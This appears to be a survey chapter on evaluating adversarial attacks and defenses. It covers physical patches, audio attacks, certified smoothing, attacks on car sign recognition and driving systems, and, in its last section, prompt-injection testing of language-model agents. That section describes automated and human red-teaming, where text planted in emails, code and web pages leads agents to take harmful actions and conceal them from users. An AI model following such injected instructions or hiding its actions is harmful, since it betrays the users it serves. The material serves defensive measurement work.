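Benign failure rates differ between conditions, so Jefferson and Ortiz Marrero (2020), in *Robust Assessment of Real-World Adversarial Examples*, proposed measuring a separate baseline for each one. For a patch $P$ and a set of conditions $E$, their score is

$$S(P,E) = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e \in E}\frac{f_{\varnothing,e} - f_{P,e}}{n},$$

where $n$ is the number of video frames per condition, $f_{\varnothing,e}$ is the number of detections without a patch, and $f_{P,e}$ is the number with it. The score is the average attack gain over the conditions. It equals 1 if the detector always finds the object without the patch and never finds it with the patch. A negative score means that the patch helps the detector.

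In one experiment, researchers tried to hide a green vase from a detector by fixing small printed patches to a clear plastic sheet between the vase and the camera. They recorded 500 frames in each of 20 conditions, which combined five distances, two lamps and two positions. The detector missed the vase in 22 percent of frames without a patch, and each patch's score is the increase over that rate. With the weakest adversarial patch, the detector missed the vase in 36 percent of frames, for a score of only 0.135. A plain white square scored 0.241, and the best adversarial patch scored 0.536.

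With the vase an inch behind the sheet under an LED lamp, the detector never found it without a patch but found it in all 500 frames with the white square. In another condition, the detector found the vase in 298 of 500 frames without a patch and in none with the best patch. The patch could not have done better, but it scored only 0.596 in that condition. The researchers acknowledge that a weak attack and a poor baseline can produce the same score.

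The experiment also has two measurement flaws. In one condition, the detector marked the vase twice in most frames, producing 955 detections in 500 frames and a score of −1.91, although the minimum should be −1. Counting each frame at most once would raise that patch's overall score from 0.424 to at least 0.469. The researchers also measured the baseline only with the vase in the center, then reused it for the off-center position.

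*AdvScene*, a later paper, uses the same idea and renders each scene with and without the patch. It reports attack gain for each range of views when the attack aims to cause any error or hide an object, and the plain success rate when the attack aims at a chosen label. The plain rate makes sense for a chosen label because a difficult view alone will rarely produce that label.

### Why one trial is not enough

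Jefferson and Ortiz Marrero recorded 10,000 frames per patch, but like the road-sign videos, these frames contain much less information than the same number of independent trials. They tested four patches, including the white square, in 20 conditions of 500 frames each. In 53 of the 80 combinations, the number of detections was either 0 or 500. When they compared results across the two positions, none of the four scores differed significantly from zero.

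Repeated trials are more useful when noise can change the outcome. In *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network*, Protopopov (2026) played each attack recording ten times through a portable speaker to a laptop's microphone. An attack succeeded only if the speech recognizer produced exactly the attacker's sentence. The best recording succeeded four times. At that rate, a tester who played it once would have a 60 percent chance of seeing it fail.

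Ten plays still give only a rough estimate, because four successes are compatible with a true success rate from 12 to 74 percent. The word error rate, which is the number of word errors divided by the number of words in the intended sentence, gives more detail. It averaged only 9 percent for this recording, so even the failures came close to the attacker's sentence.

### Noise as a defense

Some defenses add noise, for instance by randomly altering each input before the model processes it. An attack calculated for one random alteration may fail on the next, so the attack success rate drops. Much of this benefit can disappear when the attacker accounts for the randomness.

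Let $\eta$ be the random noise that the defense adds. Instead of attacking one draw of $\eta$, the attacker looks for an input $x'$ that maximizes the model's average error,

$$\mathbb{E}_\eta\big[L(f(x'+\eta),\,y)\big].$$

This is expectation over transformation, applied to the defense's noise instead of changing views. The attacker can estimate the slopes of this average by drawing the noise many times. The random error in the estimate shrinks with the square root of the number of draws, so 100 draws give a tenth of the error of a single draw.

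Protopopov designed each recording to work in more than 700 simulated rooms at once. Recordings designed without simulated rooms never succeeded. With simulated rooms and all other settings the same, the best recording succeeded in four of ten plays, and the word error rate fell from 87 to 9 percent. Creating the recording took 11.5 hours instead of about 1 hour. An unknown room presents the attacker with a problem similar to that of a random defense.

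Noise still gives some protection against an attack that averages over it, because the attacker needs an input that fools the model under most draws of the noise, and this may require a larger change than the perturbation budget allows. But an attacker who can retry needs only one draw to succeed. An input that works on 20 percent of draws has a 67 percent chance of succeeding at least once in five independent tries. A tester should therefore use an attack that averages over the noise, and run each input many times.

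### Turning noise into a guarantee

Randomized smoothing, the defense that takes the most common answer over many noisy copies of an input, can prove that no sufficiently small change alters that answer. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) defines the smoothed classifier $g$ as

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c\; \mathbb{P}\big(f(x+\eta)=c\big), \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

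The noise in each pixel value independently follows a bell curve, and $\sigma$ sets its strength. A small change to $x$ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies slightly. Because the old and new clouds overlap so much, the vote shares can change by at most a known amount.

Let $p_A$ be a lower confidence bound on the probability of the most common answer, and $p_B$ an upper bound on the probability of the runner-up. The answer then stays the same for every change smaller than

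$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve. *Position* (2025) gives this formula while arguing that such proofs do not yet make a model secure. With $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.99$ and $p_B = 0.01$, $R$ is about 1.16. If the vote is closer, with $p_A = 0.8$ and $p_B = 0.2$, $R$ drops to 0.42.

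The guarantee covers only the vote, not the model's answer on a single copy. The model must also work well on noisy inputs, or the vote will be too close to prove anything. Because the defender estimates the probabilities by sampling, the guarantee has a small chance of being false. *LipNeXt* (2026) puts this chance typically below 0.1 percent, but considers even that too high for critical security uses. It also notes that each image requires thousands to tens of thousands of runs of the model.

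The radius grows slowly as the number of copies increases. If every copy gives the same answer, 1,000 copies support a radius of about 2.5σ at 99.9 percent confidence, and 100,000 copies support about 3.8σ.

The guarantee also covers only very small changes. The formula measures a change as the square root of the sum of squared changes to all pixel values. If those values run from 0 to 1, turning one pixel from black to white is a change of 1.73, which exceeds the radius of 1.16, and an adversarial patch changes far more than one pixel.

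Because a guaranteed answer can still be wrong, researchers report certified accuracy, which *KAN-Robust-Bench* (2026) defines as the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and whose radius is at least a chosen size. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) introduces a method with higher certified accuracy than standard smoothing and nearly ten times its speed. In the paper's comparison of earlier methods on small color photographs in ten categories, the best one certified 69.8 percent of pictures at a radius of 0.5 but only 29.2 percent at 3.0. The radius limits the sum of the absolute changes to all pixel values, so 3.0 is just enough to turn one pixel from black to white. Without training on noisy pictures, the same method certified only about 10 percent, no better than guessing.

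*LipNeXt* instead limits how sharply the network's output can change as its input changes. This gives a guarantee without random sampling, and the paper extends the method to models with billions of parameters.

Certified accuracy is a lower bound on true robust accuracy, and accuracy measured under an attack is an upper bound. The gap between them shows how uncertain the true value is, provided both use the same inputs and the same limit on changes. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports gaps of up to 30 percentage points. Part of the gap arises because its attack figure excludes inputs that the model got wrong before the attack, while certified accuracy counts them as failures.

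### Audio attacks played through the air

An attacker who plays a sound through a loudspeaker loses some control over what the microphone records. *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection* (2025) lists background noise, echo and the weakening of sound with distance as reasons an attack may fail.

*Whispering Under the Eaves* (2025) uses such sounds to protect privacy. Its tool, AudioShield, alters speech so that speech recognizers transcribe it incorrectly. In a room of 5.44 by 3.56 meters, the researchers played ten altered recordings from a laptop to phones running three voice assistants. An attack succeeded if the assistant produced a transcript with a character error rate above 50 percent:

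| Assistant | 10 cm | 20 cm | 50 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Assistant | 10/10 | 7/10 | 5/10 |
| Amazon Alexa | 4/10 | 5/10 | 3/10 |
| Apple Siri | 10/10 | 10/10 | 8/10 |

The researchers played each recording three times and kept the best result. With a measured success rate of 5 out of 10, the success rate of a single play could be 21 percent if all the recordings are equally effective and the plays are independent, or 50 percent if half of the recordings always work and the others never do.

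Background noise seems to have helped some attacks. One older method succeeded against Google Assistant in 3 of 10 cases at 10 centimeters and 5 of 10 at 20 centimeters. The researchers explain that the assistant heard most words correctly at the shorter distance, and that noise at the longer distance caused more errors. The assistant may have made those errors with unaltered speech too, but the table has no results for unaltered speech, so a tester can't subtract them. With ten recordings, the difference could also be due to chance.

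Another method scored zero against Alexa at every distance because its recordings were so noisy that Alexa produced no transcript. The test counts this as a failed attack, although preventing a transcript might be enough for a speaker who wants privacy.

The study gives noise levels for a separate test at 50 centimeters, in which AudioShield apparently altered the speech after a device recorded it. Pooling the results for both devices, both recognizers and all three speakers gives success rates of 91 percent in a meeting room at 38.4 decibels, 61 percent in a bedroom at 40.2 and 76 percent outdoors at 51.3. The loudest place did not have the lowest rate, so noise level alone does not predict the result.

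*Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) includes a control for the effect of playback. The researchers played 100 spoken sentences through a loudspeaker and recorded them on smartphones, with and without the attack. The word error rate was 7.45 percent for the unaltered speech and 78.23 percent under attack, so playback alone explains little of the error. They tested only one indoor setup at a fixed volume.

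*Sirens' Whisper* (2026), a study of jailbreaks hidden in near-ultrasonic sound, tested the attack under controlled background noise. A second speaker played office, restaurant, park and street sounds at 50 and 60 decibels, measured at the receiving device. One of the study's two performance scores stayed between 0.72 and 0.78 throughout, so ordinary background sound gave little protection against this attack.

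Background noise can also make a defense block harmless requests, an error that a test in a quiet room would miss. Liu and colleagues built a filter that separates the voices in a recording and blocks commands that seem to come from a second speaker. It wrongly blocked none of 200 harmless requests with public station noise in the background, but 28 with cafeteria noise and 70 with office meeting noise.

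## Does the system fail when its model is fooled?

Even tests with real cameras and microphones usually score the model's output. In a car, software combines that output with other frames, earlier detections and data from other sensors before it affects anyone, and there is often a human driver as well. A model-level success rate counts wrong outputs, while a system-level rate counts how often the whole system fails at its job, as SABER does by measuring vehicle speed and completed missions. Either rate can be higher than the other.

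### Published attacks on four commercial cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested whether attacks from academic papers work on cars that people can buy. They borrowed or rented four car models from 2023 and 2024 that read road signs with a camera and display them to the driver. One car recognizes only stop signs, two recognize only speed limits, and one, which they call C2, recognizes both, giving five functions to attack.

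The researchers chose three attacks, named RP2, SIB and FTE, that hide a sign by covering part of it with a printed pattern. All three had transferred between academic models in earlier physical tests. None had public code, so the researchers rebuilt them and designed a version of each attack on each of two detectors. Testing these six versions on five functions gave 30 combinations. They tried each combination three times on the roof of a parking structure, on sunny afternoons, driving toward the sign at 5 mph from about 50 meters away.

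An attack succeeded if the display failed to show the sign when the driver needed it, which is before the car passes a stop sign or as it passes a speed limit sign. The timing for speed limits is later because these cars show a new limit only once they reach the sign.

Without an attack, the cars displayed every sign. The attacks had no effect in any run for 28 of the 30 combinations and succeeded in all three runs for the other two. The overall success rate was 6.67 percent, compared with an average of 51.6 percent for transfer attacks in the original papers.

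RP2 and SIB each succeeded once, both times by hiding the stop sign from C2. Their published transfer rates were 18.9 and 46.1 percent, while FTE, at 89.8 percent, failed on every car. The published rates therefore predicted neither the overall result nor which attack would work.

The low average is useful for estimating risk across many kinds of car, because it shows that a rate from academic models can be far too high. But it understates the risk for C2. Two of the six attacks on its stop-sign function worked every time, and an attacker who can rent the car can try all six and use one that works. A full round of tests took the researchers only a little over two hours per car.

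Each combination was run only three times, so an attack that failed all three times could still have a true success rate as high as 63 percent, and one that succeeded all three times could have a true rate as low as 37 percent. The researchers think more runs would probably give the same results, because no combination produced both successes and failures.

They also estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2 percent of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That figure counts all sales of five brands, but they tested one model from each of four brands and listed a fifth to keep the cars anonymous. Without the untested brand, the share would be roughly 19 to 30 percent, depending on which brand it is.

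### Signs that the car remembers

Wang and colleagues found one possible reason for the low success rate. They parked each car, showed it a sign for one to three seconds, hid the sign for up to a minute, and then drove past where it had been. Three of the four cars still treated the sign as being there. The researchers call this spatial memorization, meaning that the car stores the sign and its location and discards them only after passing that location. Ordinary tracking software typically keeps an object in memory for no more than three seconds.

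To hide a sign from such a car, an attack must work at every moment when the car could detect it. To make the car see a sign that isn't there, an attack needs to work only once. With ten independent moments, the chances are:

| Success rate at each moment | Hiding a real sign | Faking a sign |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | Over 99.9% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 10% | Almost 0% | 65% |

The asymmetry is reversed for a defender, because a defense against hiding has to restore the detection only once, while a defense against fake signs has to work every time.

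Memory does not explain the whole result. The only car without it resisted all six attacks, probably because the patterns failed to transfer to that car. C2, the only car that any attack fooled, did have memory, so the two successful attacks must have prevented every detection that lasted long enough for the car to remember.

The slow driving probably also made it harder to hide a sign than it would be on a road. A car takes about 13 seconds to cover 30 meters at 5 mph and 2.2 seconds at 30 mph. If the system stores a sign after detecting it for one second, an attack with an independent 90 percent chance of working each second would hide the sign on 24 percent of the slow drives and 79 percent of the fast ones.

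### Checking the formulas

Testing commercial cars is expensive, so Wang and colleagues propose formulas that estimate system-level success from ordinary model tests. Let $d$ be the distance over which the model normally detects the sign, $v$ the car's speed, and $t$ the time the car needs to store a detection. The car then has $m = d/(vt)$ chances to remember the sign. If the tester divides the distance into $n$ equal stretches and measures a success rate $f_i$ in each, the estimates are

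$$S_{\text{hide}} = \prod_{i=1}^{n} f_i^{\,m/n}, \qquad S_{\text{fake}} = 1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-f_i)^{m/n}.$$

The exponent divides the $m$ moments evenly among the $n$ stretches. The formulas are correct if the moments are independent and the success rate is constant within each stretch.

The paper also presents a theorem that faking is never harder than hiding when the two attacks have the same $f_i$. Its proof works only when $m = n$. For example, for one stretch with a success rate of 50 percent and two moments, the formula for faking gives 75 percent, but the sum that the proof substitutes for it gives 25 percent.

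The theorem still holds if the car has at least one full moment to see the sign ($m \ge 1$), but it can fail if $m$ is below 1. Let $g$ be the geometric mean of the success rates $f_i$ and $h$ the geometric mean of the failure rates $1-f_i$, so that $S_{\text{hide}} = g^m$ and $S_{\text{fake}} = 1-h^m$. A geometric mean never exceeds the ordinary average, and the averages of $f_i$ and $1-f_i$ add up to 1, so $g + h \le 1$. Raising $g$ and $h$ to a power $m \ge 1$ cannot increase them. Therefore $g^m + h^m \le 1$, so $S_{\text{hide}} \le S_{\text{fake}}$.

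In the paper, the gap between faking and hiding peaks at 93.8 percentage points, for five moments with a success rate of 50 percent each. At 90 percent each, the gap is 41 points.

The researchers then applied the formula for hiding to attacks with full knowledge of the model. The last column below uses the same measured success rates, but only for a car at 30 mph that needs one second to store a sign:

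| Attack | Average success per frame | System-level rate in the paper | Formula at 30 mph, one second |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% | 15% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% | 70% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 7% |

The paper's rates are lower mainly because they average over storage times from 0.05 seconds to one second. The tests on the parked cars showed that one second is enough, but not whether a shorter time would be. To estimate system-level success reliably, a tester has to measure the shortest time that is enough.

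The formulas can also reverse the ranking of two attacks. SIB's method for hiding signs had about three times the per-frame success rate of its method for faking them, but at the system level the faking method succeeded more often, at 87.6 percent versus 45.1 percent.

### When the moments are not independent

Successive views of a sign, like the video frames discussed earlier, are not independent. If an attack had the same outcome in every view, ten views would be equivalent to one. At a success rate of 90 percent, hiding a sign and faking one would then each succeed on 90 percent of drives.

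Real cases probably lie in between. Suppose a hiding attack works at 99 percent of moments on bright days and 81 percent on dull days, and both kinds of day are equally common. The average is still 90 percent, but the attack now succeeds on 51 percent of drives instead of 35. If a faking attack works at 19 percent of moments on one kind of day and 1 percent on the other, it succeeds on 49 percent of drives instead of 65.

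Correlation narrows the gap between the success rates of hiding and faking. But if both attacks have the same pattern of successes, hiding cannot become more likely to succeed than faking, because an attack that works at every moment also works at least once. The tests on commercial cars are consistent with strong correlation, since every combination either succeeded in all three runs or failed in all three. To measure the correlation, testers can record whole drives and count how many contain no detection long enough to be remembered.

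### Closed-loop driving tests

A sign missing from a display does not show that the car would crash, so researchers use simulators to measure accidents safely. In an open-loop test, the model receives recorded data, and its decisions do not affect its later inputs. In a closed-loop test, the simulated car moves as the model directs, so an early mistake changes every later image. Closed-loop tests can therefore count driving failures. *AD²* (2026), for example, counts collisions and red lights run, and records whether the car gets stuck for more than 180 seconds.

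In *ReasonBreak*, Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues (2026) ran both kinds of test on Alpamayo 1 and Alpamayo 1.5, two NVIDIA driving models. These models take camera images and a text instruction, write a short explanation of what the car should do, and plan a path. The attacker could only garble the instruction by scrambling words, changing capitals or altering characters, much as a poor speech-to-text system might.

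In the open-loop test, the researchers tried up to 100 garbled versions of the instruction on each of 195 recorded samples. They counted a path attack as successful if any version increased the path's average error by more than one meter. An attack on the explanation succeeded if its meaning changed enough. They then compared collision rates with and without garbling, using only the successful attacks:

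| Model | What changed | Attack success rate | Collision rate without the attack | Collision rate with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1 | Explanation | 83.6% | 8.6% | 7.7% |
| Alpamayo 1 | Path | 33.6% | 9.8% | 15.6% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | Explanation | 42.2% | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | Path | 11.5% | 0% | 10.7% |

Attacks that changed the explanation had the highest success rates but did not increase collisions overall, because the explanation and the path were only weakly related. Scoring only the explanation would have greatly overstated the danger.

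For the closed-loop test, the researchers ran 50 clips in a simulator and used one random garbled instruction at each step, without searching for the most harmful one. They counted an attack as successful if the car's distance from the reference path, averaged over several consecutive steps, exceeded its distance without the attack by more than a set amount. The attack succeeded on 72 percent of clips with Alpamayo 1 and 48 percent with Alpamayo 1.5. For Alpamayo 1, successful attacks added about three or four collisions, or roughly one for every 9 to 12 successful attacks.

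Small counts like these are uncertain. They are also net changes, because Alpamayo 1.5 often left the road without an attack and some attacks happened to prevent this. The simulator is also somewhat random, so a second run without an attack might stray farther than the first. Subtracting the error of one normal run does not fully remove this effect. Testers could measure this effect by repeating the normal runs and scoring them as if they were attacks.

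*Off the Rails* (2026) also found a large difference between the two kinds of success. On one driving log, a patch designed to cause collisions had a 100 percent attack success rate against all four models, but the largest increase in collision rate was from 16.7 to 33.3 percent. A random pattern also scored 100 percent against one model but did not change its collision rate.

Other attacks do change how the car drives. In *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026), cars share sensor data, and a malicious car misreports its position by up to half a meter. In a closed-loop simulation, this made the victim brake needlessly on 9 of 12 roads where it had driven normally without the attack. On average, it lost 52 percent of its speed within a second.

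An attack is more likely to affect driving if the errors it causes form a believable sequence. In *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion*, Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2026) designed a fixed pattern for a vehicle that makes the vehicle's apparent position shift a little more in each frame as another car approaches. Tracking software might discard a single odd detection, but it treats this steady drift as a vehicle cutting in. The attack caused hard braking in up to 87.5 percent of cases. The tests used recorded drives, so the braking did not change the later frames.

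### Why the distance matters

An earlier simulation shows that an attack can often fool a detector without making a car run a stop sign. For *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) printed five published stop-sign attacks and filmed them at distances of 4 to 45 meters. On average, the detectors missed the signs about 45 percent of the time. The researchers then used the miss rates measured at each distance to simulate a car with tracking, planning and braking. At 25 to 35 mph, none of the attacks caused a violation in settings where the car stopped correctly when not attacked.

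The attacks worked mostly at long range. At 30 mph, the car needs about 15 meters to stop. Under one attack, it still detected the sign in 90.4 percent of frames between 15 and 20 meters, which was early enough to stop.

Part of the model-level success was not due to the attacks either. RP2 had the highest rate, 71.2 percent, but its target detector never found an unaltered stop sign beyond 20 meters. Averaged over the same distances, the detector missed 66.4 percent of unaltered signs, so the attack added only about 5 percentage points. The later study of commercial cars uses the same distance figures for RP2, so its 56.8 percent average also includes many failures that would have happened without an attack.

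Wang, Luo and colleagues then redesigned three of the attacks to work best just before the car has to start braking. The average model-level rate rose modestly, from 55 to 74 percent, but because the improvement came at the right distance, the violation rate rose from zero to about 72 percent.

The original attacks' violation rate of zero depends on the simulated car's settings. The car's tracker discards a sign only after the detector misses it in a set number of consecutive frames. If the detector misses 90 percent of frames independently, it will miss five in a row 59 percent of the time, but forty in a row only 1.5 percent of the time. When the researchers varied the tracker and the braking strength, one of the original attacks caused violations in an average of 18 percent of runs. The simulation also treated misses within each distance range as independent, but correlated misses would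 make the tracker more likely to lose the sign.

The result for stop signs does not extend to every object. In the same simulator, a published T-shirt pattern that hides pedestrians led to collisions in 47 percent of runs, even without the redesign. The results include no runs with an ordinary shirt, so some of these collisions might have happened without the pattern.

### Can good system design replace a robust model?

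Raff, Benaroch and Farris argue in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* that most companies should protect the system around a model instead of making the model robust. A robust model is less accurate on clean inputs and can take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computation to train. A company faces these drawbacks all the time, even if attacks are rare.

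They express the trade-off as a break-even calculation. Let $A$ be the accuracy of the ordinary model, $z$ the accuracy that a robust model gives up, and $q$ the share of inputs that are attacks. An ordinary error costs $c_n$, and a successful attack costs $c_a$. The calculation assumes that every attack fools the ordinary model, and that the robust model is as accurate on attacks as on other inputs. Before training costs, the robust model is worth using if

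$$c_a\, q\,(A-z) > c_n\,(1-q)\,z.$$

The left side is the harm from the attacks the robust model stops, and the right side is the harm from its additional errors on ordinary inputs. If both kinds of error are equally harmful, the condition becomes $z < qA$. With 95 percent accuracy and attacks making up 1 percent of inputs, a robust model is worthwhile only if it lowers accuracy by less than 0.95 percentage points.

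Raff and colleagues recommend several cheaper measures. A company can require a credit card or access key to use the model, add handwritten rules that are hard to evade, and retrain regularly so that old attacks stop working. It can also have people check a random sample of predictions to estimate $q$. For a hat with a printed pattern that defeats face recognition, Raff and colleagues suggest that a person could crop out the pattern, and they note that such an obvious disguise may attract attention.

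The argument is persuasive for many business systems, but the result depends heavily on how much harm each kind of error does. If a successful attack does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary error, the robust model in the example is worthwhile even if its accuracy is nearly 48 points lower. In a car, missing a stop sign could easily do 100 times as much harm as slowing down unnecessarily. The share of attacks may also grow once people learn that an attack works.

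Raff and colleagues accept that antivirus software needs robust models, because attackers can buy it, study it on their own computers and test malicious files against it. They accept the same for other models that companies release to users, if motivated attackers can reverse-engineer them. A car fits this description well, since an attacker can buy or rent the same type of car.

Good system design also requires another safeguard that can catch the error. The drivers of the four commercial cars could still see a stop sign that the display missed. A driverless car that relies on the same camera model and has no map of stop signs would have no such backup.

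### When the safeguards share the weakness

In *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025) tested how well other safeguards protect a car whose model has already failed. They ran OpenPilot, a driver-assistance system with more than 10,000 users, in a closed-loop simulator and changed its model's output directly, using errors that earlier studies had produced with patches. The attack on the model therefore always succeeded, and the test measured only what happened after the model failed.

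The researchers ran 120 simulations for each of three kinds of error: the model overestimated the distance to the car ahead, misjudged the curve of the road, or did both. With no safeguards, every simulation ended in an accident. Some of these would have happened anyway, because OpenPilot had accidents in 12 of 120 runs without an attack, 10 of them in a scenario where the car ahead suddenly brakes to a stop.

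For the distance errors, the results depended on where the emergency braking system got its data:

| Safeguard | Accidents prevented |
|---|---|
| Emergency braking with an independent sensor | 100% |
| Emergency braking with the model's false distances | 19% |
| Driver who reacts after 2.5 seconds | 40% |

The same braking system prevented fewer than a fifth of accidents when it shared the model's false information about the road, and every accident when it did not. Counting safeguards is therefore not enough to judge robustness. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) studies controllers that depend only on what the car perceives, and cites earlier work in which small perception errors led to much larger control failures. A test should include an attack on the data that the model and its safeguards share, with every safeguard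 running.

An independent sensor helps only with the failures it can detect. For the steering errors, emergency braking with independent data prevented 41 percent of accidents, because it is designed to avoid hitting the car ahead, not to keep the car in its lane. A driver with a reaction time of one second prevented 78 percent, but one who took 3.5 seconds prevented only 40 percent. These drivers followed fixed rules in a simulation, so real drivers may do better or worse.

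Safeguards can also interfere with each other. When the model made both kinds of error, a driver alone prevented 69 percent of accidents. Adding independent emergency braking and a check that blocks extreme control commands lowered that to 52 percent. Chen and colleagues attribute the drop to the braking system, which overrides the driver. But in their results, the driver and the command check without emergency braking prevented only 38 percent, so the command check may be the larger problem.

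## How are language-model defenses measured in actual use?

Language models in use have safeguards around them, mostly filters that screen what the model reads, writes or does. A benchmark that runs fixed attacks on the model alone therefore omits much of what determines how well the whole system works in use. Attackers can try again after a failure, and an agent's tools can send real emails and delete real files. Developers replace their models every few months, so published results soon describe an older product. Because nearly all users are honest, a defense that blocks even a small share of ordinary requests can obstruct many people.

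### One attempt and many

Developers publish prompt-injection results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 1, 2026) covers two tests that give very different impressions of how well the model resists prompt injection.

One benchmark, from the security company Gray Swan, has 1,804 fixed attacks in 37 scenarios. Participants in public competitions wrote the attacks, and Gray Swan selected ones that had worked on several models. In the test, Fable 5.1 had its standard filters on, but not the ones Anthropic built for prompt injection. The attack success rate was 0.1 percent with one attempt, 0.7 percent with 10 and 1.0 percent with 15.

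The other test used Shade, an automated attacker from the same company, which made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios. Anthropic gives results with and without probes, which are filters that inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it. These are the figures with the models' reasoning mode on:

| Model | Successful attempts, no probes | Successful attempts, probes | Scenarios with a success, no probes | Scenarios with a success, probes |
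|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 2.05% | 31 of 40 | 18 of 40 |
| Opus 5 | 2.68% | 0.39% | 27 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.30% | 0.09% | 7 of 40 | 5 of 40 |

For Fable 5.1, the probes cut successful attempts by 78 percent but vulnerable scenarios by only 42 percent. The number of vulnerable scenarios matters more if the attacker needs only one success and can keep trying. The successes were concentrated in certain scenarios. If every attempt had the same 2.05 percent chance of success, 200 attempts would succeed at least once in about 98 percent of scenarios, rather than the observed 45 percent.

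The two tests rank the models differently. After 15 attempts on the benchmark, Fable 5.1 had a lower attack success rate than Opus 5 (1.0 against 4.8 percent), but it did worse on every measure in the coding test. Anthropic accurately calls Fable 5.1 its most robust model to date on the benchmark, but that description would mislead someone choosing a coding agent.

Anthropic describes the coding test as deliberately permissive, because real attackers know less about the target and risk detection if they keep trying. Shade had trained on the same 40 scenarios, but against earlier Claude models, and Gray Swan ran it unchanged on the new ones. The result of 18 out of 40 may therefore be too high for an attacker who doesn't know the target well and has only a few tries, and too low for one who can practice on Fable 5.1 itself.

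Older results also show attacks succeeding more often with repeated attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports success rates against Claude Opus 4.5 of 4.7 percent for one attempt, 33.6 percent for ten and 63 percent for a hundred. The setting can matter as much as the number of attempts. VentureBeat reports that Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6 percent without safeguards and 57.1 percent with them.

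A perfect score in one setting is weak evidence of robustness in another. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports zero successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios, but Shade successfully attacked the same model in 11 of 40 coding scenarios with the probes on.

### What the published rates leave out

A benchmark can change while its name stays the same. The Decoder's article on Opus 5 gives the attack success rate against the model on Gray Swan's benchmark as 2.0 percent after 15 attempts. The later card for Fable 5.1 gives 4.8 percent for Opus 5. Anthropic had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to the results it reports, which probably explains much of the increase.

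Anthropic made room for them by dropping older models that participants had attacked in recent competitions. It reasoned that attacks tailored to a model make that model look worse than others. By the same reasoning, Fable 5.1's 0.1 percent may make it look better than models that were targeted, since nobody wrote any of the 1,804 attacks for it.

The benchmark also compares products more than models. Gray Swan tested other companies' models through their public services, with whatever safeguards those include. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic's cybersecurity and biology filters redirected 23 percent of all runs, and about half of the coding runs, to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Attacks succeeded at about the same rate against both models, but only five succeeded in all, one of them against the older model.

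Even the test settings can change unnoticed. Gray Swan found that some runs labeled "no reasoning" in earlier cards had used reasoning, because a default setting of Anthropic's service had changed.

OpenAI tested its models with its own automated attacker, GPT-Red. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05 percent of direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the system's instructions. It failed on 3.77 percent of attacks in which a tool supplied material containing the attacker's instructions, and two related models failed on 3.32 and 2.94 percent. These rates are averages over attempts, so they don't show how many scenarios had at least one successful attack. Fable 5.1 with probes had an average rate of 2 percent, but at least one attack succeeded in nearly half of the scenarios.

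In Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems*, automated methods write the malicious text, and testers then try it in many conversations the attacker has not seen, which makes the attacker's job harder. SecurityWeek reports that one automated attack in an email scenario succeeded 99.8 percent of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 53.6 percent against Gemini 2.5. The newer Google DeepMind test of Gemini 4 Argon, described earlier, left out the model's usual defenses.

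All of these results go out of date quickly. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) appeared ten weeks after the card for Fable 5.1, and anyone who switched to the new model needed new measurements.

### A competition with 464 attackers

Automated attackers may miss attacks that people would find, so Gray Swan also runs public competitions, with support from AI companies and government institutes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyzes one in which 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes. The competitors tried to hijack agents running on 13 models by planting text in emails, code, web pages and similar material.

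In most scenarios, an attack had to pass two judges. A program checked whether the agent had taken a particular harmful action, such as marking an urgent email as read. A language model then scored the agent's final reply from 0 to 10 on whether it concealed the attack from the user, with 7 as the threshold.

After the organizers removed duplicates, 8,648 of 271,588 attempts (3.2 percent) had succeeded. Success rates by model ranged from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants succeeded at least once against Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

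Participants saw the agent's response before deciding whether to submit an attack for judging, and they submitted only 67,634 attacks. The published rate counts every unsubmitted attempt as a failure. Dividing successes by submissions instead gives a rate of 12.8 percent. The requirement to conceal the attack also lowers the rate. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16 percent of attempts, but only about half of those passed both judges.

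Participants could read the whole conversation in advance and knew exactly which action to cause. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are within a single turn. This claim is too strong, because the average includes beginners' attempts. The researchers also warn against treating the rates as measures of security in deployment.

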